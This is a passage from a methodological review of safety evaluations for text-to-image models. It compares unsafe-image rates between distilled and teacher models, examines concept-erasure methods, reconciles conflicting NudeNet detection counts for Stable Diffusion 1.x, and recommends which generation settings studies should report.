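FLUX Schnell was slightly safer than FLUX Dev. Its unsafe rate was 23.5% against 25.6% when measured with NudeNet, and 56.2% against 61.1% with the safety checker. Ziv and Sharif leave Schnell out of their comparison of teachers and students because its teacher is unknown. The teacher may not be FLUX Dev, which is itself distilled from the closed model FLUX Pro.

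This is a fair reason to exclude Schnell if the question is how distillation changes a model. It matters less to someone choosing between the two models, since the faster one produced fewer nude images on these prompts. Without Schnell, the evidence that distillation raises the rate comes from only two student models, each trained once.

#### Violence and milder prompts

The violence results in the paper's appendix only partly match the nudity results. Q16 flagged 62.3% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 56.4% of those from its distilled student, Turbo. The any-of-5 rate also fell, from 79.7% to 74.8%. The per-image drop is about twice its margin for new prompts. Turbo was safer than Large here, which is easy to miss because the two models appear in separate tables. For FLUX, the SCFM student was less safe than Dev, as it was on nudity, with a rate of 59.7% compared with 54.6%.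 Schnell's rate was also 59.7%, although it was safer than Dev on nudity.

Turbo is less safe than its teacher on explicit prompts but safer on violent ones, at least according to these detectors, so the claim that distillation makes models less safe is too broad.

Patel and colleagues distilled Stable Diffusion 1.5 into an LCM student and found almost no difference between the two models on I2P. NudeNet detected 291 exposed body parts in the teacher's images and 290 in the student's, with similar numbers for each body part. If the detections were independent, an increase of about 16% could have gone unnoticed, but an increase of a third, like Turbo's, would probably have shown up.

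I2P is a much milder prompt list than the one Ziv and Sharif used for their main results. On I2P, NudeNet flagged 4.5% of Turbo's images, compared with 32.3% on the explicit prompts. Distillation may mainly affect prompts that ask directly for nudity, which would be consistent with stronger built-in guidance.

Patel and colleagues also report that another LCM student had more detections than its own base model, so even LCM students don't all behave alike. Detections differed greatly between few-step models in their tests. On I2P, NudeNet found 744 exposed body parts in images from the LCM version of DreamShaper 8, a model based on Stable Diffusion, and 308 in images from SD-Turbo.

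### Concept erasure works less well on most students

Safety methods developed for slow models can be less effective on the few-step models distilled from them. Ziv and Sharif found that after concept erasure with ESD, NudeNet flagged 8.2% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 15.0% from its distilled version, Turbo. Part of that gap existed before the erasure, but the relative reduction in flagged images was also smaller for Turbo (53%) than for Large (66%).

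The size of the problem depends on the method and the student. ESD's relative reduction was 78% on FLUX Dev and 74% on its SCFM student. UCE, which edits the weights directly with a formula, achieved a slightly larger relative reduction on Turbo than on Turbo's teacher, but it was weak on both.

ESD trains the model so that its prediction for an unwanted concept c moves toward

v(x, ∅) − η · [ v(x, c) − v(x, ∅) ],

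which is the guidance formula with a negative scale. The method therefore depends on the difference in brackets, the direction toward the concept. Ziv and Sharif argue that built-in guidance distorts this direction. In Turbo, the direction for "nudity" was between 1.2 and 3.9 times as long as in its teacher, and the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.30, where 1 would mean that they were the same. For the SCFM student, which had undergone much lighter training, the similarity to its teacher was 0.64.

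Heavily distilled models were also more sensitive to small changes in their weights. A small random change to Turbo's weights altered its predictions about 2.3 times as much as a similar change altered its teacher's. For the SCFM student, the ratio was about 1.1. Fine-tuning a model this sensitive may have unpredictable effects, especially near the start of generation, where the few-step models were most sensitive.

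The explanation is plausible, but one of Ziv and Sharif's own experiments doesn't fit it neatly. FLUX Dev lets the user set the guidance scale, so they ran the erasure with guidance turned off, which should give a less distorted direction. This made the erasure worse, leaving a NudeNet rate of 13.8% instead of 8.2%. They describe their analysis as a diagnosis, not a full causal account.

Few-step models don't seem inherently harder to fix. DICE, an erasure method that Ziv and Sharif designed for few-step models, lowered Turbo's NudeNet rate to 3.2%, below the teacher's rate after ESD. Patel and colleagues used a different method, based on consistency between steps, and reduced detections from their Stable Diffusion 1.5 student from 290 to 19. The teacher had 21 after a comparable method for slow models. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that removed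 unwanted concepts from SDXL-Turbo 36 percentage points more often, on average, than the best existing method did with one-step generation.

Some safety methods are tied to particular steps and would need changes before a fair test on a distilled student model. Han and Lee's method intervenes nine times during 50 steps, or six times during 28, but on the same schedule it would not intervene at all in a four-step run. All but the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion start too late to affect a four-step image.

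### Another study with the opposite result for Turbo

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, by Leng, Chu and colleagues, also compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its distilled student, Turbo. Each model generated ten images for each of 30 prompts in a set called TemplateLong. OpenAI's moderation tool labeled 28.0% of Large's images unsafe, compared with 20.0% of Turbo's.

Thirty prompts are too few to be confident about an 8-point difference. If the intraclass correlation is 0.49, the margin of error for new prompts is between 5 and 16 points, depending on how similarly the two models respond to each prompt. Someone at the same company could easily write another 30 prompts that favored the other model.

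The detector also changes the answer. Leng and colleagues labeled the images again with a second classifier, named Unsafe Diffusion:

| Prompt set | Prompts | SD 3.5 Large | Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P sample | 220 | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Lexica | 404 | 18.7% | 21.6% |
| 4chan | 500 | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Template | 30 | 41.0% | 43.0% |
| TemplateLong | 30 | 38.3% | 33.7% |

With this classifier, Turbo's rate is higher on three of the five sets. On TemplateLong it is still lower, but the gap shrinks from 8.0 to 4.6 points.

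Leng and colleagues chose their main classifier by comparing three candidates with human labels on 400 images. OpenAI's tool agreed with people 89.2% of the time, Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and the Stable Diffusion safety checker 59.0%. The checker's low score is weak evidence about how well it recognizes nudity, because it mainly looks for sexual content and the images came from tests that also covered violence, hate, politics and disturbing content. The score is therefore only a weak reason to doubt the results of Ziv and Sharif, who relied partly on the checker.

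Differences in the kinds of harm tested may explain much of the disagreement. Ziv and Sharif's main comparison covers only nudity, where Turbo did worse than its teacher, while TemplateLong covers all five kinds of harm. If Turbo produces nudity more often than its teacher but violence less often, as the results with Q16 suggest, its overall rate could be lower on a mixed list. Publishing the TemplateLong scores by category would help test this, although each category has only a handful of the 30 prompts.

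TemplateLong's prompts are also long and complicated, because Leng and colleagues wrote them by expanding short template phrases into full, more detailed sentences. A student that had lost some of its teacher's ability to follow long descriptions might leave out the harmful parts. But this can't fully explain Turbo's lower score, because Turbo also scored lower on the I2P sample, whose prompts weren't expanded this way.

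The settings could also matter, but Leng and colleagues don't give the number of steps or the guidance scale for either model. If they ran Turbo with external guidance on top of its built-in guidance, or with far more than four steps, they tested a different configuration from the one in *Haste Makes Waste?*. This is less of a concern if they used the default settings, but readers can't check whether they did.

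### What might lie behind a higher or lower rate

Even if a student's measured unsafe rate differs reliably from its teacher's, distillation may not have changed the model's tendency to generate harmful content.

Distilled models often produce less varied images from the same prompt, and this seems to be true of Turbo. Fitting a beta distribution to its NudeNet rates on the explicit prompts gives an intraclass correlation of about 0.46, compared with 0.36 for its teacher, so its five images for a prompt more often get the same label. At the teacher's correlation, Turbo's any-of-5 rate would have been about 64% instead of 58.7%, so the any-of-5 comparison understates how much the per-image rate rose.

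Less variety doesn't explain the rise in the unsafe rate. In the extreme case, for each prompt, the student would always produce the outcome, safe or unsafe, that was more common for the teacher. Most of the explicit prompts gave safe images more often than unsafe ones, so under the beta fit the student's per-image unsafe rate would be about 18%, compared with the teacher's 24%.

**Prompt adherence** is a better candidate. A student with strong built-in guidance may be more likely to draw what an explicit prompt describes. Tests by Leng and colleagues on 50 crude prompts from 4chan provide some support. In those tests, 66% of Turbo's images were garbled or contained only text, compared with 80% of the teacher's, so Turbo had 1.7 times as many intelligible images in which a detector could find something harmful. That could account for some of Turbo's higher unsafe rate on the full 4chan set,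 though that rate was about six times the teacher's.

The same argument makes the TemplateLong result harder to explain. Garbled images mostly count as safe, so if Large also produced more of them on TemplateLong, it should have had the lower unsafe rate there, but it had the higher one.

General quality measures give no evidence that students follow prompts better overall. Ziv and Sharif found that both students scored slightly lower than their teachers on a human-preference benchmark. Patel and colleagues' LCM student also matched its prompts less closely than its teacher did, as measured by CLIP. Neither evaluation tests the short, explicit prompts that matter here, so a student could still be better at following those.

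Image quality might also cause detection errors, especially at the low NudeNet threshold of 0.2, where smooth skin or a distorted body could be enough to trigger a flag. NudeNet made many such errors in the tests by Xiang and colleagues, even at a threshold of 0.45. For similar reasons, *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a multimodal language model as its main judge of nudity. It also reports NudeNet results at a threshold of 0.7 to allow comparison with older work.

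Both students also had higher rates under the safety checker, which works very differently from NudeNet. This is somewhat reassuring, but both detectors could still be misled by the same kind of artifact. Ziv and Sharif didn't have people label their images, which they point out would require annotators to look at a lot of explicit material.

People could label a fairly small sample, with one image from Large and one from Turbo for each of 400 prompts, without knowing which model made which. If labels on the same prompt correlate at 0.5, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4.4 points, which is small enough to tell whether most of the 8-point gap in NudeNet's rates is real.

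## Why published rates for Stable Diffusion 1.x differ

Published unsafe rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 range from 0.27% to 95.7%. Each version's weights have stayed the same since its release, so most of that range must come from differences in prompts, settings, detectors and counting methods.

### The published figures

Three early figures still serve as reference points. Schramowski and colleagues found that 39% of the images version 1.4 generated from I2P prompts were inappropriate. Gandikota and colleagues ran the same 4,703 prompts once each, with the seeds stored in I2P, and found exposed body parts in 796 images (17%). In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used four other prompt lists and a classifier they had trained, and got a rate of 18.9%.

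Newer papers mostly use version 1.4 as the unmodified baseline when testing a safety method. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 646 NudeNet detections for it on I2P, while *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists 209. Kil and colleagues took new measurements of the model on four sets of nudity prompts.

| Study and version | Prompts and images | Generation settings | Detector | Result |
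|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schramowski and colleagues, 1.4 | I2P, 10 images per prompt | LMS sampler, guidance scale stored with each prompt | Q16, or NudeNet for exposed genitalia | 39% of images |
| Gandikota and colleagues, 1.4 | I2P, 1 image per prompt, stored seeds | Guidance 7.5; sampler and steps not stated | NudeNet, nine exposed body parts; threshold not stated | 796 images (17%) |
| Qu and colleagues, 1.4 | 1,434 prompts from four lists, 3 images each | | Own classifier, five kinds of harm | 18.9% of images |
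| Shi and colleagues, 1.4 | I2P | Protocol of an earlier erasure paper, SNCE | NudeNet, eight body parts | 646 detections |
| Kim and colleagues, 1.4 | I2P | Guidance 7.5, 50 steps | NudeNet at 0.75, six body parts | 209 detections |
| Kim and colleagues, 1.4 | 88 I2P prompts, 5 images each | Guidance 7.5, 50 steps | NudeNet at 0.75, four body parts | 35.2% of images |
| Kil and colleagues, 1.4 | Four nudity sets of 79 to 1,000 prompts, fixed seed per prompt | DDIM, 50 steps, guidance 7.5 | NudeNet at 0.8 | 63.3% to 88.7% |
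| Kil and colleagues, 1.4 | The same images | The same | Qwen3-VL, full violations only | 33.1% to 74.2% |
| Komaei Koma and colleagues, 1.4 | 200 nudity prompts, 20 seeds each | | Open-NSFW2 above 0.5 | 85.2% of images |
| Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 1.5 | I2P | Guidance 7.5 | Q16 or NudeNet | 42.2% of images |
| Patel and colleagues, 1.5 | I2P | | NudeNet | 291 detections |

The early papers leave out some settings. Gandikota and colleagues give neither a sampler nor a step count for their I2P run. Schramowski and colleagues name the sampler in their protocol but not the step count. The section on image generation in *Unsafe Diffusion* gives the number of images per prompt but no sampling settings.

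### Reconciling 646 and 209

Both totals are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the full I2P list, and both come from NudeNet. Here they are by body part:

| Exposed body part | Shi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 183 | 103 |
| Male breasts | 46 | 11 |
| Buttocks | 44 | 34 |
| Female genitalia | 21 | 12 |
| Male genitalia | 10 | 49 |
| Anus | not counted | 0 |
| **Subtotal** | **304** | **209** |
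| Bellies | 171 | not counted |
| Armpits | 129 | not counted |
| Feet | 42 | not counted |
| **Total** | **646** | **209** |

Most of the gap comes from which body parts each paper counts. Bellies, armpits and feet account for 342 of the 646 detections, leaving 304. Kim and colleagues also count the anus, but this adds no detections.

Kim and colleagues report 134 fewer detections of breasts, buttocks and female genitalia but 39 more of male genitalia, which accounts for the remaining gap of 95 detections.

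A stricter threshold could explain the decrease, since Kim and colleagues use a fairly high one, 0.75. The decrease ranges from 23% for buttocks to 76% for male breasts, but a single threshold could cause such different decreases if NudeNet gives higher confidence scores to some body parts than to others.

The increase probably arose because the two studies used different versions of NudeNet, matched its labels to body parts differently, or generated their images in different ways. A stricter threshold can't explain it, since that only removes detections. Different seeds are also unlikely to explain it, because if both studies had the same underlying rate and the detections were independent, a split as uneven as 49 to 10 would occur less than one time in a million.

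A difference in detector version seems the most plausible explanation. Gandikota and colleagues describe a version of NudeNet with 16 classes, while the current version has 18. They also checked images by hand and found that NudeNet often reports male genitalia where there are none. Kim and colleagues' results fit that pattern. Male genitalia make up 49 of the 209 detections for the unmodified model, but 15 of the 20 that remain after the most thorough erasure method in their table. Either the method removes female nudity much better than male nudity, or many of the 49 are false alarms that no erasure method can remove.

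Excluding detections of male genitalia, the totals are 294 and 160. A stricter threshold alone could produce this gap. Running both configurations on the same 4,703 images would show whether it does.

### From detections to a rate

A count of detections gives only an upper limit on the number of unsafe images. If each I2P prompt produced one image, the 304 detections come from at most 6.5% of the images, and the 209 from at most 4.4%. With bellies, armpits and feet included, the limit is 13.7%.

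The rate also has a lower limit if a study counts each body part at most once per image. The 183 detections of female breasts would then come from 183 different images, so the rate would be between 3.9% and 6.5%. If a study counts both breasts of one person separately, the rate could be lower than 3.9%.

The 17% from Gandikota and colleagues probably includes bellies, armpits and feet, since their nine exposed body parts would match the eight in the larger total plus the anus. If those three parts make up the same share of the 796 images as of the 646 detections, about 375 images would remain without them, or 8%. This conversion is rough because it treats images and detections alike. The stored seeds may also have raised the count of 796, if they recreate the pictures that got the prompts into I2P.

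Pan and colleagues also reported a figure that doesn't fit these limits, a nudity rate of 61% at a guidance scale of 7.5, apparently for version 1.4. If they used I2P's 931 sexual prompts with one image each, about 570 images were flagged for nudity, far more than the 304 detections across all of I2P. They may have counted more body parts, set a lower threshold or used NudeNet's whole-image classifier.

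### From 39% to 6.5%

The 39% and 6.5% rates come from the same model version and prompt list, so the prompts can't explain the difference. The number of images per prompt can't explain it either. The main remaining explanations are the definition of harm and the detector.

Schramowski and colleagues used NudeNet only for exposed genitalia. The newer papers found 31 and 61 such detections, at most 0.7% and 1.3% of images. If the older NudeNet behaved similarly, Q16 alone must have flagged about 38% of the images. One can then get from the old figure to the new ones in three steps:

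- dropping Q16 lowers the rate from 39% to about 1%;
- adding breasts and buttocks raises it to at most 4.4% or 6.5%, depending on the paper;
- adding bellies, armpits and feet raises it to at most 13.7%.

The first step is by far the largest, but it combines two causes. Some of the images that only Q16 flagged show violence, self-harm or other harmful content that a nudity detector doesn't detect. Others are harmless images that Q16 flagged by mistake.

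Estimates of how many of the 39 points are false alarms differ widely. Schramowski and colleagues assumed a false positive rate of roughly 9%, which would make about 6 of the points false alarms. Qu and colleagues compared Q16 with human labels on generated images and found that only 49% of its flags were correct, which would make about 20 of the points false alarms. Their labels cover a different mix of prompts and their own five kinds of harm, so the 49% may not hold for I2P. Checking 400 randomly chosen flagged I2P images by hand would give the share of false alarms to within about 5 percentage points.

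The definition of harm can also change which model looks safer. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images. Gandikota and colleagues counted 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0, about half as many as from version 1.4. Schramowski and colleagues measured rates of 40% for version 2.0 and 39% for 1.4. The filter seems to have reduced nudity without reducing the other kinds of harm that Q16 detects.

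### How much the prompts matter

Qu and colleagues ran version 1.4 on four prompt lists and judged every image with the same classifier:

| Prompt list | Prompts | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| Captions of ordinary photographs (MS COCO) | 500 | 0.27% |
| Toxic posts from 4chan | 500 | 18.1% |
| User prompts from Lexica | 404 | 39.3% |
| A template filled with harmful phrases | 30 | 68.9% |

The highest rate is about 250 times the lowest. The 0.27% rate represents four images out of 1,500. At least one of the four was a real failure, a sexually explicit picture generated from a caption about a teddy bear asleep on a woman's bosom.

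The overall rate of 18.9% depends on the size of each list. The harmless captions supply over a third of the images, and without them the rate would be 28.9%. If all four lists counted equally, the rate would be 31.6%.

The nearly equal rates of 39.3% on Lexica prompts, 39% on I2P and 39.9% in a preliminary run by Qu and colleagues measure three different things. I2P's prompts also came from Lexica, but the keywords, the detector and the definition of harm were all different, so the 39.3% is not a replication of the 39%. The preliminary run used Q16 on 4,047 prompts, mostly from 4chan.

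The choice of prompts within I2P also has a large effect. Kim and colleagues generated five images for each of 88 I2P prompts with nudity scores above 50%. NudeNet flagged 35.2% of these images for exposed breasts, buttocks, female genitalia or anus. Across all of I2P, NudeNet made 149 detections of the same body parts at the same threshold, so it flagged at most 3.2% of images. Selecting the high-scoring prompts therefore raised the rate at least elevenfold.

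The 35.2% is also well below 50%, which every selected prompt had exceeded in the original I2P run. Chance variation in the original ten images per prompt probably explains some of the decrease, though a change of detector version or threshold could contribute.

Kil and colleagues selected the 60 prompts with the highest Q16 scores in each I2P category. Across the six categories other than sexual content, Q16 flagged 71% of version 1.4's images on average. Schramowski and colleagues' results average about 40% for all the prompts in those six categories. Using Q16 both to choose the prompts and to judge the images favors a high rate.

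### Baselines copied from earlier papers

Some published figures repeat earlier measurements. An appendix table by Gandikota and colleagues compares ESD with the unmodified model and two settings of SLD in seven categories of harm. All 21 values for the unmodified model and SLD match those of Schramowski and colleagues to the last digit. Fresh seeds would almost never reproduce all of them, so the values are almost certainly copies. The same 39% in several papers may therefore come from one measurement.

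Copying a method's scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning it can change a ranking. Gandikota and colleagues disclosed that they took SLD's image-quality scores from the original paper, and they reported their own rerun in a footnote. SLD's medium setting had an FID of 16.90 in the original paper and 18.71 in the rerun. A stronger version of ESD scored 17.27, which is worse than SLD's original score but better than the rerun.

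The table by Shi and colleagues seems to contain a copying error. According to its row for SLD's medium setting, detections of female genitalia rose from 21 to 72 while armpits fell from 129 to 3. The numbers make more sense in another order:

| Body part | No method | SLD, as printed | SLD, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 183 | 47 | 39 |
| Female genitalia | 21 | 72 | 1 |
| Male breasts | 46 | 3 | 26 |
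| Male genitalia | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Buttocks | 44 | 39 | 3 |
| Feet | 42 | 1 | 21 |
| Bellies | 171 | 26 | 72 |
| Armpits | 129 | 3 | 47 |

In the reordered column, detections decrease for every body part, as one would expect from a safety method. Someone probably copied the row from a table that listed the body parts in a different order. Reordering the counts doesn't change the total of 212, but it does change the rate for intimate body parts. If we exclude feet, bellies and armpits, SLD removes 40% of detections with the counts in the printed order and 76% with them reordered.

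If the row came from another paper, its 212 detections may have a different baseline than 646. The table's reduction of 434 would then mix results from two experiments. It is unclear whether the 646 is a new measurement.

Even without copying, results for the same safety method can differ greatly between papers. SPM and RECE in the table below are two other concept erasure methods. The middle column leaves out feet, bellies and armpits.

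| Method | Shi and colleagues, all | Shi and colleagues, intimate parts | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 304 | 209 |
| ESD | 121 | 33 | 80 |
| UCE | 186 | 75 | 71 |
| SPM | 56 | 18 | 137 |
| RECE | 66 | 18 | 68 |

SPM removes 94% of intimate detections in one paper and 34% in the other. Among the four methods, it ties for first in the first paper and comes last in the second. False alarms for male genitalia don't explain the difference, because SPM's reduction in the second paper is still only 31% without them. The two groups may have used differently trained versions of SPM. Copying SPM's 56 detections into a table with Kim and colleagues' 209 as the baseline would give a 73% reduction that neither group measured.

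Rerunning every method avoids these problems and can give unexpected results. Kil and colleagues ran all four SLD settings on MMA-Diffusion's 1,000 adversarial prompts. NudeNet flagged 87.1% of the unmodified model's images and between 89.8% and 94.0% of those generated with the weak, medium and strong settings, although the same three settings had lowered the rate on I2P.

### The causes by size

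The table lists the causes that researchers have measured on Stable Diffusion 1.x, roughly from largest to smallest.

| Cause | Measured change | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt list | 0.27% to 68.9% | Model, classifier |
| Selection within I2P | At most 3.2% to 35.2% | Model, detector, threshold, body parts |
| Harm definition and detector together | 39% to at most 6.5% | Model version, prompts |
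| NudeNet or Qwen3-VL | 13 to 32 points | Images |
| Which body parts count | 646 to 304 detections | Images, detector |
| Guidance scale, 7.5 to 10 | 42.2% to 44.9% | Model, prompts, detectors |
| Seeds | Standard deviation of 3 to 4 points with 79 to 151 prompts | Model, prompts, settings, detector |

The order of the factors depends partly on how much each study varied the factor it tested. Switching between two lists of adversarial nudity prompts may change the measured rate less than switching between two detectors, and a guidance scale below 3 lowers the nudity rate far more than one would expect from the table.

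The estimate of the seed effect comes from three repeated runs by Kil and colleagues on small prompt sets. I2P has 4,703 prompts, so the effect there should be well under one percentage point. Chance therefore explains almost none of the differences among the published rates of 39%, 17% and 6.5%.

The table omits the sampler and step count because there is no direct measurement of their effect on these versions. Indirect evidence suggests they matter little. Xiang, Hong and colleagues also scored I2P images with Q16 and NudeNet, and got 42.2% for version 1.5, compared with 39% for version 1.4 in the other study. The rates differ by only about 3 points, even though the studies used different model versions and probably different samplers and seeds. Larger effects could have cancelled out, but that seems unlikely.

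It is also hard to rank the unit of counting against the other causes of the differences. On newer models, an any-of-10 rate (the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe image in 10) can be twice the per-image rate. Nobody can convert the NudeNet totals from numbers of detections to numbers of images without the individual results.

### An experiment that would settle the rest

A crossed experiment would test every combination of the factors, so that each factor's effect could be measured separately. It could use 500 prompts from each of four lists: a random sample of I2P, I2P's sexual prompts, adversarial nudity prompts and harmless captions. Each prompt would run on versions 1.4 and 1.5, at guidance scales of 5 and 7.5, with the DDIM and LMS samplers, and with 25 and 50 steps. That makes 16 combinations and 32,000 images, each with a fresh seed. At five seconds per image, generation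 would take about 44 GPU-hours.

Researchers could then compare each setting with its alternative on every list, using 4,000 images for each of the two. With an unsafe rate of 25% and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference for these prompts would be about 1.3 percentage points if the setting affects all prompts similarly. The design would also show whether, for example, the step count matters more at one guidance scale than at the other.

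The same 32,000 images can be used to compare detectors. The researchers would run Q16, a vision-language model and at least two versions of NudeNet on all of them, and save every score and bounding box instead of only the final labels. Anyone could then recalculate the rate for any threshold, list of body parts or counting unit, including those used to get the 646 and the 209.

People would still have to label a sample, because detectors alone can't separate differences in the definition of harm from detector error. The sample should include flagged and unflagged images from each list, and the labels should record whether each image is unsafe and what kind of harm it shows. With those labels, one could divide the 38 points that Q16 contributes on I2P into nudity, other harm and false alarms.

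## What a study should report about its generation settings

A study can state its main settings in one sentence. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used the DDIM sampler with 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used DPM-Solver with 20 steps and the same guidance scale. Both papers test ways of removing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including UCE, and because they report these settings, readers can see that they sampled UCE's images differently.

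Other papers use settings that someone else chose. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes each prompt's seed and guidance scale from the I2P file. These settings are easy to reuse, but the guidance scale then varies between prompts, and the stored seeds may recreate the images that got the prompts into I2P.

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, ran five models at the default settings of the Diffusers software and listed those settings in an appendix. The list is useful because the defaults differ a lot between models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large uses 28 steps and a guidance scale of 7.0, FLUX.1 Dev uses 50 steps and a scale of 3.5, and SDXL uses 50 steps and a scale of 5.0.

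*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models on 2,669 prompts. Neither its section on experiment settings nor its supplementary list of models gives the sampler, step count, guidance scale or seeds.

The table covers these five papers and the I2P experiments by Xue and colleagues. They are examples, not a random sample of the field. A blank means the paper's main account of its experiments doesn't state the item, though it may appear in an appendix or the code.

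| Paper | Sampler | Steps | Guidance scale | Seeds | Images per prompt | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | DDIM | 50 | 7.5 | 30 random seeds | 30 | GroundingDINO |
| *SPEED* | DPM-Solver | 20 | 7.5 | | 1 to 10 | CLIP score, celebrity classifier |
| Xie and colleagues | DDIM | 50 | From I2P | From I2P | | NudeNet at 0.6 |
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | Defaults, listed | Defaults, listed | Defaults, listed | | | People, and three moderation tools |
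| *T2ISafety* | | | | | | ImageGuard |
| Xue and colleagues | | 30 | 7.0 | Rule starting from 42 | 10 | NudeNet at 0.6, or Q16 |

None of the six studies gives an interval for the rates in its main results table. Giakoumoglou and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals for the precision and recall of their moderation tools, so they could have done the same for the rates.

### What a detailed record makes visible

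Xue and colleagues give the fullest record of the six. They also state the numerical precision and the batch size, warn that the software may cut off long prompts, and check that every prompt has exactly ten images. They published enough detail for a reader to find several problems.

The study's seed for image k of prompt i is 42 + i + k, so neighboring prompts share nine of their ten seeds, and the 47,030 images use only 4,712 different seeds. This hardly affects the overall rate of unsafe images, since even a fairly large seed effect of 5 points would add an error of less than 0.1 points. Using 42 + 10i + k would have given every image its own seed.

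The resolution is a bigger concern. One passage gives the size of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's I2P images as 512 by 512 pixels, while a later one, about runs with the safety method, gives 256 by 256 as the default. If the unmodified model ran at the larger size and the modified one at the smaller, the difference in resolution could explain some of the drop from 45.71% to 25.69%. Both sizes are well below the roughly 1,024 by 1,024 pixels the model was designed for.

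Their guidance scale of 7.0 for FLUX.1 Dev is also ambiguous, because this distilled model can run with two different guidance scales. Their list of generation parameters omits the sampler.

*T2ISafety* gives much less detail about its generation settings. It reports safety rates to three decimals, although a rate near 50% on its 1,787 toxicity prompts has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points if each prompt had one image. SDXL's unsafe rate on these prompts was 17.4%, compared with 48.9% for its distilled few-step version, SDXL-Turbo. Without the step counts and guidance scales, it is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the models themselves, and so how strong the evidence about distillation is.

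The paper also reports two very different safety rates for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on hate prompts, 54.3% in its comparison of concept erasure methods and 96.9% in its breakdown by category. With 298 prompts, chance can't explain a gap this large. The two tables may come from different runs or use different definitions, and a record attached to each table would have shown which.

### Denominators and units

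The number of images can mislead if a paper doesn't say how the images were grouped. To test the removal of celebrities, *SPEED* always used 500 images of the erased people, which means 50 images each for 10 celebrities but only 5 each for 100. If images of the same celebrity have an intraclass correlation of 0.49, the 500 images give about as much information as 20 independent images when there are 10 celebrities, and about as much as 169 when there are 100.

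Some of the 500 images also seem to be missing from the results. After the method RECE had erased 10 celebrities, a classifier still recognized them in 0.34% of images. If every image counts equally, 500 images could only give a multiple of 0.2%, whereas 0.34% fits one recognized image among roughly 294. The classifier probably found no usable face in the other 200 or so. Reporting how many images had no usable face would help readers tell whether a method ruins faces or replaces them.

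A study should state which unit its margin of error treats as the sample, such as the image or the concept. Weng and colleagues erased ten everyday concepts, such as "airplane" and "cat", and made 150 images for each. With ESD, the erased concept still appeared in 26.5% of the 1,500 images. Treating the images as independent gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, but treating the ten concepts as the sample gives about 9.6 points. The wider margin is the right one for predicting how ESD would do on other concepts of this kind, and calculating it requires the results for each concept, which Weng and colleagues published.

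A breakdown by body part can also show differences between papers with similar totals. Xie and colleagues counted 659 NudeNet detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, close to the 646 that Shi and colleagues counted. But Xie and colleagues had more detections of exposed female breasts (289, compared with 183) and fewer of all other body parts.

### The case for ignoring the settings

In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested ten Stable Diffusion models and chose the sampler, guidance scale and step count for each based on that model's description. They wrote that such configurations optimize performance "without significantly influencing the capabilities to generate inappropriate or harmful content", but they didn't test this assumption.

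For unmodified models, changing the guidance scale or the number of steps within the usual range has little effect on how often they produce unsafe images. Raising the guidance scale from 7.5 to 10, or cutting the steps to 16 as in *Haste Makes Waste?*, changed the per-image rate by less than three percentage points.

The assumption fails at guidance scales below 3, where Pan and colleagues saw the nudity rate rise steeply. It also fails for safety methods whose strength depends on the guidance scale. There is less evidence about resolution. *ART* suggests that images at some resolutions could be less toxic, but its samples were small.

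In Schneider and Hagendorff's study, the choice of prompts is probably a bigger source of error than the settings. The safest model, Stable Diffusion 3, produced unsafe images 45% of the time, and the least safe, Epic Realism, 82%. Ordinary differences in settings are unlikely to explain a gap that large. But if these rates come from the study's 40 general prompts with 20 seeds each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.49, the margin of error for Stable Diffusion 3 on new prompts is about 11 points. Models that rank next to each other could easily swap places if the study were repeated with another 40 prompts.

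A study can use reasonable settings without testing many alternatives, but it should still state them. If two studies report guidance scales of 7.5 and 10, a reader can treat the difference as minor, but without those numbers the reader can't rule out that one study used 1.5.

### General guidance

Existing guidance covers parts of this, but mostly in general terms. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard summary sheet for AI models that includes how the developer estimated the uncertainty of each result, for example by averaging five runs. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) calls for documentation of test sets, metrics and tools, and for measures of uncertainty.

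NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to state in a checklist whether they give the experimental details and error bars. They can answer no if they explain why. Under the checklist's guidelines, authors should name the sources of variation that their error bars cover.

None of these documents is specific to image generators, so none recommends reporting the guidance scale or sampler. The model-card example of averaging five runs also omits the variation between prompts. The guidance by Keller and colleagues covers that variation, but its examples are language models.

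OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives counts, but the 2.5 card gives only percentages for the sexual category, so readers have to guess the number of prompts. Publishing the counts would take no extra work. To calculate an uncertainty interval from a count of images, readers also need to know how many of the images share a prompt.

### A minimum record

The table shows a record for a hypothetical study of nudity in generated images. The settings are the Diffusers defaults that Giakoumoglou and colleagues list for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

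| Item | Entry | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with a hash of the weights file; Diffusers 0.35.1; 16-bit precision | New versions can change defaults and rounding |
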